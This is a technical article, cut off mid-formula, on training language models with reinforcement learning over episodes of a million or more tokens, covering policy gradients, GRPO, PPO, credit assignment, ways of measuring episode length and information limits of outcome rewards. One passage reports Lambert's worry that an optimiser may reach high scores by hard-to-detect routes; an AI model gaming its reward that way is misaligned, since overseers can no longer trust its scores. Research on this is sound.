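# Reinforcement learning over episodes of 1 million to 100 million tokens

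## Episodes, model calls and policy updates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They have used it heavily on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. At first an attempt was usually a single answer. Developers now also train on attempts in which the model works for hours, runs commands, reads their output and receives one score at the end. Such an attempt can run to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which strains parts of the method that worked well on short answers.

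A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action in a given situation. The model's weights, billions of numbers that training changes, determine the probabilities.

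*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The model writes a few lines of code, and three tests run the function on inputs with known results. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training repeatedly samples several answers to each of many questions, updates the weights to make the correct answers more likely, and returns to the same questions. Lambert and others call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the score comes from a program that checks the answer, not from a second model trained to imitate human judgement.

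### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Suppose a model is given a longer task, such as writing a program that reads bank statements and totals the spending for each month. The complete attempt, from this first prompt to the final reward, is called an episode, or in some papers a "rollout" or "execution". The model cannot open files or run code by itself, so developers use a harness, a program that builds the model's input, runs its tools and controls when the model is called again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is one such harness. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to train Alibaba's Qwen models on tasks that included building whole software repositories from written specifications.

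The harness first assembles a context of general instructions, a list of tools and the task. It sends this to the model, which generates a response, such as a command to list the files in the working folder. The request and its response make up one model call. The harness runs the command and adds the list of files to the context. The response and the tool output together form a turn. In the next call, the model reads everything so far and writes a program to parse the statements. A few turns later it runs the program and gets an error about amounts with a decimal comma. A complex harness can need hundreds of calls for a single coding problem, according to *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training models through existing harnesses.

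Each call can take in only a limited number of tokens, called the context window. When the history approaches that limit, the harness can replace most of it with a summary so that the episode can continue. Developers call this compaction. The part of an episode between two compactions is called a segment.

When the model stops or runs out of time, a separate program tests the finished work. If 31 of 40 tests pass, the reward is 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 0.775 under a rule that gives partial credit. Either way, the whole episode gets one number, called an outcome reward, which doesn't identify the call in which the model wrote the faulty line. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused the result.

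A reward of 0.775 is also hard to interpret without knowing the task's difficulty. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. To estimate the expected reward, Wang and colleagues run a group of 16 episodes for every task. The model samples its tokens at random, so the episodes take different paths and earn different rewards.

The last step is the weight update. The training program collects the recorded calls and uses only the tokens that the model generated as targets. Instructions, file listings and error messages stay in the record as context, but the program masks them so that the update does not train the model to generate them. In the repository-building runs of Wang and colleagues, each policy update makes one small change to the weights, which the optimiser computes from 32 groups totalling 512 episodes.

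### The policy gradient

Most current methods compute that change with some version of the policy gradient. For one episode with a single outcome reward, it has this form:

Δθ ∝ A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change to them, and A for the advantage of the episode. The sum runs over the generated tokens. aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is everything in the context before it, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to that token. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The formula adds up the directions that would make each generated token more likely. The update moves the weights in the resulting direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

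The sum comes from the probability of a whole episode, which is the product of the probabilities of all its generated tokens and tool outputs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The tool outputs depend on the computer and the files, and their probabilities for a given action do not change with the weights, so their terms drop out of the gradient, leaving one term for each generated token. The reward for the whole episode multiplies the entire sum.

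If the raw reward replaced A, the update would be right on average but very noisy. Lambert notes that the noise grows when rewards are sparse, because the samples are then mostly 0 or 1 and do not cluster. Subtracting an expected reward removes some of the noise, and it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as the expected reward does not depend on the action being evaluated.

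A four-token answer illustrates what the single multiplier does. The task is to write the line of code that adds two numbers, and the model produces two episodes: "return a + b", which passes the test and earns 1, and "return a − b", which fails and earns 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages, measured in standard deviations from the mean, are +1 and −1.

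| Episode | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a + b | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| return a − b | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the third token made a difference, yet all four get the same multiplier. The reward arrived once, after the last token, and the formula has no other information with which to tell the tokens apart. (The same multiplier does not mean the same change in probability. A token that the model already gave a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, whereas one at 0.5 can move a good deal.)

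Comparing the two episodes corrects some of this. "Return" and "a" occur in both, after identical contexts, so their upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. The update makes the plus sign more likely and the minus sign less likely, as it should. But the final "b" follows a different context in each episode, so its pushes don't cancel, and the update makes "b" less likely after "a −" even though "b" was not the mistake. Episodes of several hundred calls usually diverge early, and nearly every later token then has the same problem as the final "b". The method then has to rely on averages over many episodes, in which harmless actions appear about as often in good attempts as in bad ones.

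### Two sources of the advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the expected reward as the mean reward of a group of episodes on the same task. It subtracts this mean from each episode's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that episode. If 4 of 16 episodes pass their tests, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare results more weight. A lone success among 16 gets +3.87, while each of eight successes gets only +1. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed omitting the division for this reason. GRPO needs several complete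 attempts at every task. This requirement was modest in the original experiments, where *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and capped each at 1,024 tokens.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, relies on a critic, also called a value function, which predicts the final reward from an intermediate state. The critic is either a second model or an additional output of the policy model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that calculates an action's advantage from the difference between successive predictions, plus any reward that arrives in between, and can include later steps through a weighted sum. In the four-token example, suppose the model always begins with "return a" and then writes plus or minus with equal odds. An accurate critic would predict 0.5 at the start and 0.5 after "return a", then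 1 after a plus sign and 0 after a minus sign. The step-by-step differences in the correct episode are 0, 0, +0.5 and 0, so the credit goes to the plus sign, the token that determined the reward. Such a critic is hard to obtain. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is typically about as large as the policy, which adds substantially to memory and computation, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score.

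PPO and GRPO also share a way to correct for old data. The policy gradient assumes that the model generated the episodes with its current weights, in which case the data are called on-policy. After one update, the remaining episodes come from a slightly older version of the model. The number of updates between the two versions is the policy lag, or staleness. Both methods correct for it by multiplying each token's advantage by the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. They also clip this ratio, so that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the advantage favours. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average was 0.82 with this band and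 −0.39 without any limit, because one task went very badly wrong. The ratio and the clipping handle small differences between the old and new models but help much less once the two have drifted far apart.

### Lambert's framing of June 2025

In his June 2025 Interconnects post *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert, then head of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that current methods generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer when training on mathematics and code. He said the problems people were discussing for the next generation would take 1 million to 100 million tokens, and a single episode would have to include many model calls, prompts and exchanges with an environment. The lower end of the range would rise a hundredfold and the upper end a thousandfold.

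His account describes practice as of that month. In a talk from the same period, *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*, Lambert (2025) still presented the basic loop as one prompt, one completion, one score and one update, with tools and multiple turns as a complication. By September 2026, Wang and colleagues were reporting training runs with 700,000 tokens per episode. The figures are not quite comparable, because Lambert wrote about tokens the model generates, while Wang and colleagues also count tokens it reads.

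Lambert named two technical hurdles, both of which are overcome in the optimistic case he sketched. The first is very sparse credit. An algorithm would have to use one reward at the end of a sequence of millions of tokens to update on all of those tokens at once, and still learn something useful from each. The second is very off-policy data. Long episodes finish at widely different times, so to keep a reasonable speed, a training system has to learn from whichever attempts have finished, including some that began under weights that are by then well out of date. The policy-gradient algorithms in use were developed for systems in which the trainer waits for the whole batch before updating.

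Lambert considered sparsity the harder of the two. He expected the learning signal to survive in principle, but he feared over-optimisation, because with so many intermediate tokens open to change, the optimiser can reach a high score by routes that are difficult to detect. An encouraging precedent was that researchers had once thought mathematics and code would need models that score each intermediate step, but simpler methods that score only the result had proved more successful. Lambert asked whether these simple methods would work at all for very long episodes.

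He placed himself "slightly on the side of pessimism". He thought research on very long episodes was getting too close to complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning is not the leading method. He also doubted that anyone knew how to set up rewards that make a model meaningfully better at long tasks, and suspected that products such as OpenAI's Deep Research had learned from shorter ones. A further objection is that reinforcement learning has generally needed many tries at a problem, often in simulators that run many copies in parallel, and those conditions hold less often as problems get harder. Sixteen attempts at a two-hour programming task are expensive but feasible, whereas few laboratories could run a physical experiment lasting several weeks sixteen times for a single group of attempts.

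## What the length of an episode measures, and how long training episodes are now

Lambert counted only the tokens a model generates, whereas other researchers count every token it processes, or give a number of turns, or only a time limit. These figures can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same episode, so comparing two training runs is of little use unless both use the same measure.

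### Five measures of one episode

Suppose the program that reads bank statements takes the model 200 turns. The context starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the task. In each turn, the model generates 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, and the harness adds both to the context. The model generates 50 tokens a second, and each tool call takes 20 seconds.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
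|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Tokens that the model writes | 100,000 |
| Distinct tokens | Everything in the record, each token once | 410,000 |
| Processed tokens | Input and output of every call, with repeated context each time | 41.9 million |
| Turns | Responses together with their tool outputs | 200 |
| Hours | Time from the first prompt to the end of the work | 1.7 |

The processed total is so large because every call includes the whole history, so the input grows from 10,000 tokens in the first call to 408,000 in the last. Doubling the number of turns would double the generated tokens but nearly quadruple the processed tokens. The processed total also depends on the harness. If the harness compacts the history into a 2,000-token summary every 50 turns, the total falls from 41.9 million to about 12.5 million, although the model does practically the same work.

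Processed tokens are also a poor measure of computing work, because a server can cache its intermediate results for earlier context. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, about a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives the example of a coding request with 400,000 tokens of earlier context and 4,000 new ones. If the earlier part is still in the cache, the server computes only the 4,000 new tokens. If not, it must also recompute the 400,000. The count of processed tokens rises by the same amount in both cases.

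The number of tokens per turn varies, since one command may return a single word and the next a long file. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) addresses this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. Cutting every attempt off at the same step would leave attempts of different token lengths, so the study sets the limit in tokens and lets the number of steps vary.

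An episode's token count can also be a poor guide to how many hours it takes. *VSearcher* (2026) trains a model to search for information in text and images, and caps each episode at 30,000 tokens and 30 tool calls. At 50 tokens a second, the model could write that much in ten minutes, but the time limit is two and a half hours because the many episodes run in parallel during training slow one another down, especially those with many tool calls.

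### Context windows and deployed models

An episode can be much longer than the context window. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Z.AI's GLM models with windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens and allowed at most three compactions per episode. An episode could fill up to four windows, or roughly 256,000 tokens for one model and 320,000 for the other, minus the summaries and recent turns carried into each new window. Most attempts probably stayed well below that limit. On SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real problems reported in open-source software, the smaller model compacted about once per attempt on average when it summarised its own history.

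A harness can also drop old history without summarising it. The model in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) operates apps through their graphical interfaces, and its history contains only the responses from a fixed number of recent steps, so every training sequence stays short however many turns the episode lasts.

Training episodes may not fill a large context window. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a window of 1 million tokens and "million-token agentic RL", which describes how much context the training system can handle. According to codepointer, episode lengths vary widely at this scale. The system pauses generation once a set fraction of the episodes has finished, and resumes the unfinished ones in the next round. A typical episode may therefore be far shorter than a million tokens.

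Developers can also run a finished model for longer than any of its training episodes, because the harness can keep compacting. On a small scale, Li and colleagues took a model trained without compaction and switched compaction on for the test, which let its attempts extend over four windows. Lambert wrote in an Interconnects post that Deep Research generates millions of tokens per query, and he suspected that it had learned from shorter tasks. Long runs in a product are therefore weak evidence of long episodes in training.

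### From tokens to hours

Because a model generates its tokens one at a time, the speed of generation sets a minimum duration for any single chain of text.

| Tokens generated in sequence | At 50 per second | At 113 per second | At 423 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 2.5 hours | 39 minutes |
| 10 million | 2.3 days | 1.0 day | 6.6 hours |
| 100 million | 23 days | 10 days | 2.7 days |

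The rate of 50 tokens a second is an assumption. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, measured the two higher rates on the Kimi K3 model. The server reached 113 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time, and 423 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Training systems usually generate many episodes at once, which raises each processor's total output but slows each episode, so 50 is a reasonable figure for planning.

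The table leaves out the time that tools take, which can be minor in coding. codepointer reports that in the training of Kimi K3, the model's computation could account for about 98% of the lifetime of a sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which an episode runs its commands. If a task includes a laboratory experiment, the experiment could easily take nearly all of the time, and faster generation would then hardly shorten the episode.

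Sub-agents make an episode's token count a less reliable guide to how many hours it takes, because they can work in parallel. A sub-agent is another instance of a model that receives part of the task and works on it in a separate context. Suppose an episode has 10 million generated tokens, of which the main agent writes 2 million and eight sub-agents write 1 million each. If the agents work one after another at 50 tokens a second, the episode takes 2.3 days. If all eight sub-agents work at the same time, the longest sequential chain is 3 million tokens and the episode takes about 17 hours. If the harness runs only two at a time, as it did in one coding episode that Wang and colleagues describe, the chain is 6 million tokens and takes 33 hours. Adding more sub-agents cannot reduce the 11 hours that the main agent needs for its own 2 million tokens.

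*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes a system of this kind called Agent Swarm and reports that it cut completion time by a factor of up to 4.5. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* notes that separate contexts also keep a long job from overflowing a single window. Moonshot trained only the main agent and left the sub-agents' text out of the update, so an episode can contain many more generated tokens than the model learns from.

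### Training episodes documented so far

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 mix all of these measures, and many are limits that researchers set in advance. The coding experiment in *Li²SAO* (2026), one of the most recent, allows 300 turns and one hour per episode. It uses a context window of 128,000 tokens and compresses older context. At 50 tokens a second, a model could generate at most 180,000 tokens in that hour.

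| Date | Source | Documented length | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lambert, Interconnects | 10,000 to 100,000 generated tokens per answer | Estimate of usual practice |
| March 2026 | *VSearcher* | 30,000 tokens, 30 tool calls, 2.5 hours | Limits |
| July 2026 | Li and colleagues | Windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | Limits |
| July 2026 | *Kimi K3* | 1 million tokens | Context window |
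| September 2026 | Wang and colleagues, model with 122 billion weights | Around 1 million tokens, hundreds of turns, 1.93 hours | Typical size of such tasks; mean duration |
| September 2026 | Wang and colleagues, model with 2.4 trillion weights | 700,000 tokens; at least four hours for 61.1% of tasks | Reported size; slowest of 16 episodes |
| October 2026 | *Li²SAO* | 300 turns, one hour, window of 128,000 tokens | Limits |

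Published training runs use episodes of up to around a million tokens. The October experiment used much shorter episodes than the September ones, and the limits in *VSearcher* are within the range Lambert described for 2025.

The runs by Wang and colleagues on building software repositories have the most detailed timing records. With the smaller model, an episode lasted 1.93 hours on average. The slowest of the 16 episodes for each task averaged 2.96 hours, and it took at least four hours for 9.51% of tasks. With the larger model, the slowest episode took at least four hours for 61.1% of the tasks that had complete timing records.

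Because of time limits, the recorded durations also understate how long some of the work would have taken. With the larger model, the slowest episode reached the overall time limit in 38.2% of these tasks, even though the researchers had extended the limit.

The token count is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues count tokens in two ways. They say that the million tokens in such tasks include the context repeated at every call, which would make it a count of processed tokens. But their chart of token counts for the smaller model includes shared context only once. The million is more likely to be a count of distinct tokens, as in the chart, because the harness made 636 model calls in their example episode. A million processed tokens would average only about 1,600 per call, which is too few for contexts that grew to as many as 293 messages.

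Even then, the model probably did not write most of those tokens. A single chain of text generated at 50 tokens a second reaches about 350,000 tokens in 1.93 hours. Faster generation or parallel sub-agents would raise this figure, and waiting for tools would lower it. Lambert measured episodes by generated tokens, and by that measure these episodes may still fall short of the 1 million at which his next generation begins.

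No run in the table reaches 10 million generated or distinct tokens. The table is a selection and omits the technical reports of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Cursor, so a longer published run may exist, and laboratories may also train on longer episodes without publishing the details. Training episodes have very probably already passed 10 million processed tokens, since 636 calls with an average context of only 20,000 tokens add up to 12.7 million. This total is little evidence of whether learning from one final reward still works, because most of it is the same context read again. Any claim about episodes of 10 million to 100 million generated or distinct tokens is an extrapolation from runs about one-tenth to one-hundredth as long.

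## What a single final reward can teach over a very long episode

Lambert asked whether methods that score only the result would work at all for very long episodes. The argument that they will fail has three premises: a pass or fail carries too little information, tokens that made no difference to the result add noise that obscures the useful signal, and a long chain of steps almost never succeeds from end to end. Each premise follows from a simple model of training and is weaker for tasks that don't fit that model.

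### At most one bit per episode

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. If success and failure are equally likely, learning which one occurred removes one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99, because an expected result reveals little.

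In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared this limit with pretraining, where a model learns from every token of text. Each token can teach at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it can also use the preceding text. Ord thinks it stays at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

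Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against rough numbers for GPT-4. He put the model at 10¹² weights, or about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and its training text at 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprised him, since a model would need that much storage only if it learned everything available. The check shows that 3 bits per token would fit into the weights, but not that the model learned that much.

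For reinforcement learning, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and whose later version used about 23,000. At one bit per answer, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, he used an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million input and output tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that about 1 million of those tokens were output. Training on such tasks would yield less than a millionth of a bit per generated token, roughly 3 million times less than late pretraining. Extrapolating to 100 million tokens gives a limit of a hundred-millionth of a bit per token.

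The repository-building runs used batches of 512 episodes. If each episode had a million generated tokens, the rewards for the whole batch would carry at most 512 bits. At 3 bits per token, 512 million tokens of pretraining text would carry about 1.5 billion bits.

Ord noted several weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of what pretraining teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A graded score can also carry more than one bit. With 40 tests and 41 possible scores, the limit rises to 5.4 bits, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score.

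*sft v rl* (2025) collects some other researchers' objections to the one-bit figure. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a one-in-ten success. The formula supports this, giving about 20 bits for the first and 3.3 for the second. But the other 999,999 attempts provide almost no information, so the average at that success rate is only about 0.00002 bits per episode. Susan Zhang's stronger objection is that the limit comes from the decision to give one binary reward per episode, and that rewards for intermediate steps would let the information grow with episode length.

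The limit also applies only to the score, and Ord's count leaves out what the model reads during the episode. Suppose the model looks up which date format a library requires, writes its code accordingly and passes the tests. The update then makes that code more likely in similar contexts. The score contributed at most one bit, but the documentation shaped the code that the update reinforced. Long episodes with tools contain a great deal of such material.

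Experiments on short answers support the claim that the reward carries little information, but cast doubt on how much that matters. The AI company Thinking Machines studied low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In its smallest form, rank 1, it changes a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights using 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that, on two collections of mathematics problems, rank-1 training with a variant of GRPO matched the training of all weights in both peak performance and number of samples needed. It gives the same explanation as Ord, that one episode supplies a roughly constant number of bits however long it is. A small amount of information was evidently enough to make the model much better at those problems.

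Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He recalled that DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, while training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects gains in the trained areas to continue and unplanned gains elsewhere to become rarer. His hypothesis is about breadth, so even if it is right, a model might still learn long coding tasks from final rewards alone. Ord also cites Go, but that example is weaker support. A reader commented on Dwarkesh Patel's website that the Go system learned to imitate the moves selected by its own search, which gave it hundreds of bits of information per game.

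### How noise grows with length

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the example of a wrong tool call in turn 3, followed by dozens of correct actions that receive the same penalty as the mistake. A short derivation shows how many episodes it takes to average out such misplaced penalties and rewards.

The gradient of token t's log-probability is gₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), and the update from one episode of T tokens is A · Σₜ gₜ. We assume that a single token, k, decides the reward, that all tokens affect the same weights, and that the gₜ are uncorrelated and each add the same variance v to the sum.

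1. For every token other than k, the average of A · gₜ is zero. The choice there has nothing to do with the reward, and the pushes towards the possible tokens cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The average update is therefore the average of A · gₖ, which does not depend on T.
2. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so the noise in one episode has variance T · v.
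3. Averaging over N episodes reduces this to T · v / N. To keep the noise constant relative to the signal, N must grow in proportion to T.
4. Each of the N episodes contains T tokens, so the total number of tokens grows with T².

Suppose every token pushes a single weight up or down by 1. In an episode of 10,000 tokens, the random pushes typically add up to about 100, the square root of 10,000, while the decisive token contributes 1. Averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes 10,000 episodes. With a million tokens, the random pushes add up to about 1,000, and the averaging takes a million episodes.

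| Tokens per episode | Episodes needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 5.1 million |
| 1 million | 51,200 | 51 billion |
| 100 million (extrapolation) | 5.1 million | 510 trillion |

The table is based on the assumption that 512 episodes give a clear enough update at 10,000 tokens, and the formula gives the other rows. If the last row were realistic, nobody could train this way.

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for the second step. They sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and measured how far each answer's gradient was from the average in part of the last layer. The squared distance grew in proportion to the answer's length. Answers in their training experiments were at most 8,192 tokens long, so the measurements support the rule only for short answers.

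He and colleagues used the result to give long answers less weight. For two answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, their basic rule sets the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each, which under their assumptions cuts the variance of the average by 36%. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 375 steps to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 1,000. But the method relies on differences in length, so if every episode in a group contains about a million tokens, the weights are nearly equal and the noise remains.

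Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect on training itself. Their model labelled images of handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each label. The researchers then deliberately blurred the credit, so that each reward also counted towards earlier, unrelated labels. They varied the horizon h, roughly the number of labels that share the credit, from 1 to 256. Their theory predicts a gradient variance of

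Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second part vanishes, and for large h it grows in proportion to h. The number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line in h, as predicted, except at short horizons and with larger models, where the fit was worse.

In that experiment the total number of actions grew with h, whereas in the derivation above the total grows with T². They differ because the derivation assumes that only one token matters, while every label in the digit task used the same skill and affected the score. Suppose an episode's score adds up the results of K similar decisions that depend on the same weights. Each decision's link to the normalised score is weaker by a factor of √K, but all K decisions push the weights in the same direction, so the overall signal grows by a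 factor of √K. The number of episodes needed is then proportional to T/K. If K grows in proportion to T, the number of episodes needed stays the same as episodes get longer, and the total number of tokens grows only in proportion to T. A model that reads hundreds of error messages in one episode may be closer to this case than to one with a single decisive token. The benefit is much smaller with an all-or-nothing score when a single wrong decision is enough to fail the task.

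The assumption that all tokens affect the same weights is also too strict. A network has billions of weights, and a token in a file name may barely affect those that matter for choosing an algorithm. The total noise still grows with length, but less of it affects the decisive choice. Tokens also add different amounts of noise. For a choice between two tokens, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Code and copied text contain many tokens that the model is almost certain about, so the T in the formula should be the number of uncertain choices, which could be far smaller than the token count.

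The pushes are almost uncorrelated if half the episodes succeed and the data come from the current model. All advantages are then +1 or −1, and a newly sampled token's push averages zero whatever came before it. With one success in 16, the squared advantage is 15 for the success and 0.07 for each failure, so the size of the pushes depends on how the episode goes, and correlations can appear. Data from an older version of the model can also introduce correlations. In either case, the noise could grow faster than the simple formula predicts.

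The derivation is a reasonable warning for a task with one hidden decisive choice, but it is probably too pessimistic for work that repeats the same skills. Hilton and colleagues suggested that the effective horizon depends on how long the reward is delayed relative to the actions the model is currently learning, and this delay can be much shorter than the episode. Their straight line also can't support a forecast at 100 million tokens. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward did not extrapolate well from smaller to larger training runs, and it argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. Finer credit assignment would reduce the noise by giving irrelevant tokens an advantage near zero.

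### When almost every attempt fails

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the episode succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% reliability per step over 500 steps, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. One success takes 152 attempts on average, or 152 million tokens at a million tokens per attempt.

A group of 16 failures contributes nothing to a GRPO update, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Some of the failed attempts may have come much closer than others, but a pass/fail score doesn't record the difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0066, the probability that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁶, or about 10%. In an update with 32 groups, about 29 would contribute nothing.

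| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% (nearly 100%) | 0.66% (10%) | practically 0 (0) |
| 99.9% | 95.1% (55%) | 60.6% (nearly 100%) | 0.67% (10%) |
| 99.99% | 99.5% (8%) | 95.1% (55%) | 60.7% (nearly 100%) |

Each cell shows the share of episodes that succeed, followed in brackets by the share of groups of 16 with mixed results. A group is also wasted when the task is so easy that all 16 attempts pass. To keep the success rate at 50%, the error rate per step must fall in proportion as the number of steps rises, from 0.14% for 500 steps to 0.014% for 5,000.

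The few groups that do contribute produce uneven updates. A lone success gets a large advantage, which also reinforces any useless detours it took, and there is no second success to compare it with. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the result as usually no learning signal, then an outsized jump when one arrives. It also points out that if the model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is 0 and the policy gradient can't move it away from that answer.

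Rare success also reduces the information in the reward. At a success rate of 0.66%, the reward carries 0.057 bits on average, about a seventeenth of the one bit that Ord allowed. Patel explains in *bits per sample* that the information per unit of computation is the number of samples per unit of computation times the bits in each sample. Long episodes reduce the number of samples, and low success rates reduce the bits in each. The low entropy and the empty groups are two signs of the same shortage, so an estimate of the total difficulty should count it only once.

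The formula qⁿ assumes that one mistake ruins the episode, which is often false in programming. A model that runs its own tests can find many of its errors and repair them. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error unrepaired, and the success rate over 500 steps rises from 0.66% to about 61%. Training can raise the repair rate as well as reduce the initial error rate.

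Reliability also varies from task to task. Suppose half the tasks have a reliability of 99.9% per step and the other half 98.1%, so the average is still 99%. Over 500 steps, the easier half succeeds 60.6% of the time and the harder half almost never, which gives an overall rate of about 30%. Developers can start with the easier tasks and add harder ones as the model improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to length and argues that the number of turns should adapt to the model's competence instead of always being set to the maximum.

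Of the three premises, rare success does the most damage when it applies, because if every episode in a group gets the same reward, no weighting of the tokens can produce a learning signal. It is also the easiest to avoid, by choosing suitable tasks. Partial scores can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and a critic can compare a single episode with a prediction even if the whole group fails. But the partial scores must track real progress and the critic's predictions must be accurate, and both are harder to achieve for long tasks.

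### Theorems on long horizons

Theorists have studied whether longer tasks require more data even with the best possible algorithm. They usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The horizon H is the number of actions in an episode.

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least polynomially with H, even if the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved this. For a finite set of states S and actions A, with rewards that are never negative and add up to at most 1, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with high probability. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly with

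|S|⁵ · |A|⁴ · (log H)³ / ε³

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. Raising H from 10,000 to 1 million multiplies this by at most 3.4, compared with 100 in the noise derivation. The reward may arrive entirely at the last step, provided that the last state and action determine it.

The algorithm reaches this result by reusing data. It stores what happened after each action in each state, then combines these records to simulate episodes for policies it has never run. It collects a new episode only when the records are likely to run out. This works because different episodes pass through the same states many times.

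A language model's state is its whole context, which almost never repeats. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion different two-token contexts. Even for a toy problem with 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 10¹⁷ episodes before constants and logarithms. The bound is also on the number of episodes, and each episode still gets longer as H grows. The theorem proves that length alone need not make learning much harder, but its setting is far removed from GRPO on a coding task.

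Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared outcome rewards with process supervision, in which each step receives its own score. They considered offline learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only a total reward. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then passes those to any algorithm that needs a reward at every step. If the data contain D episodes, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

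H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / D)

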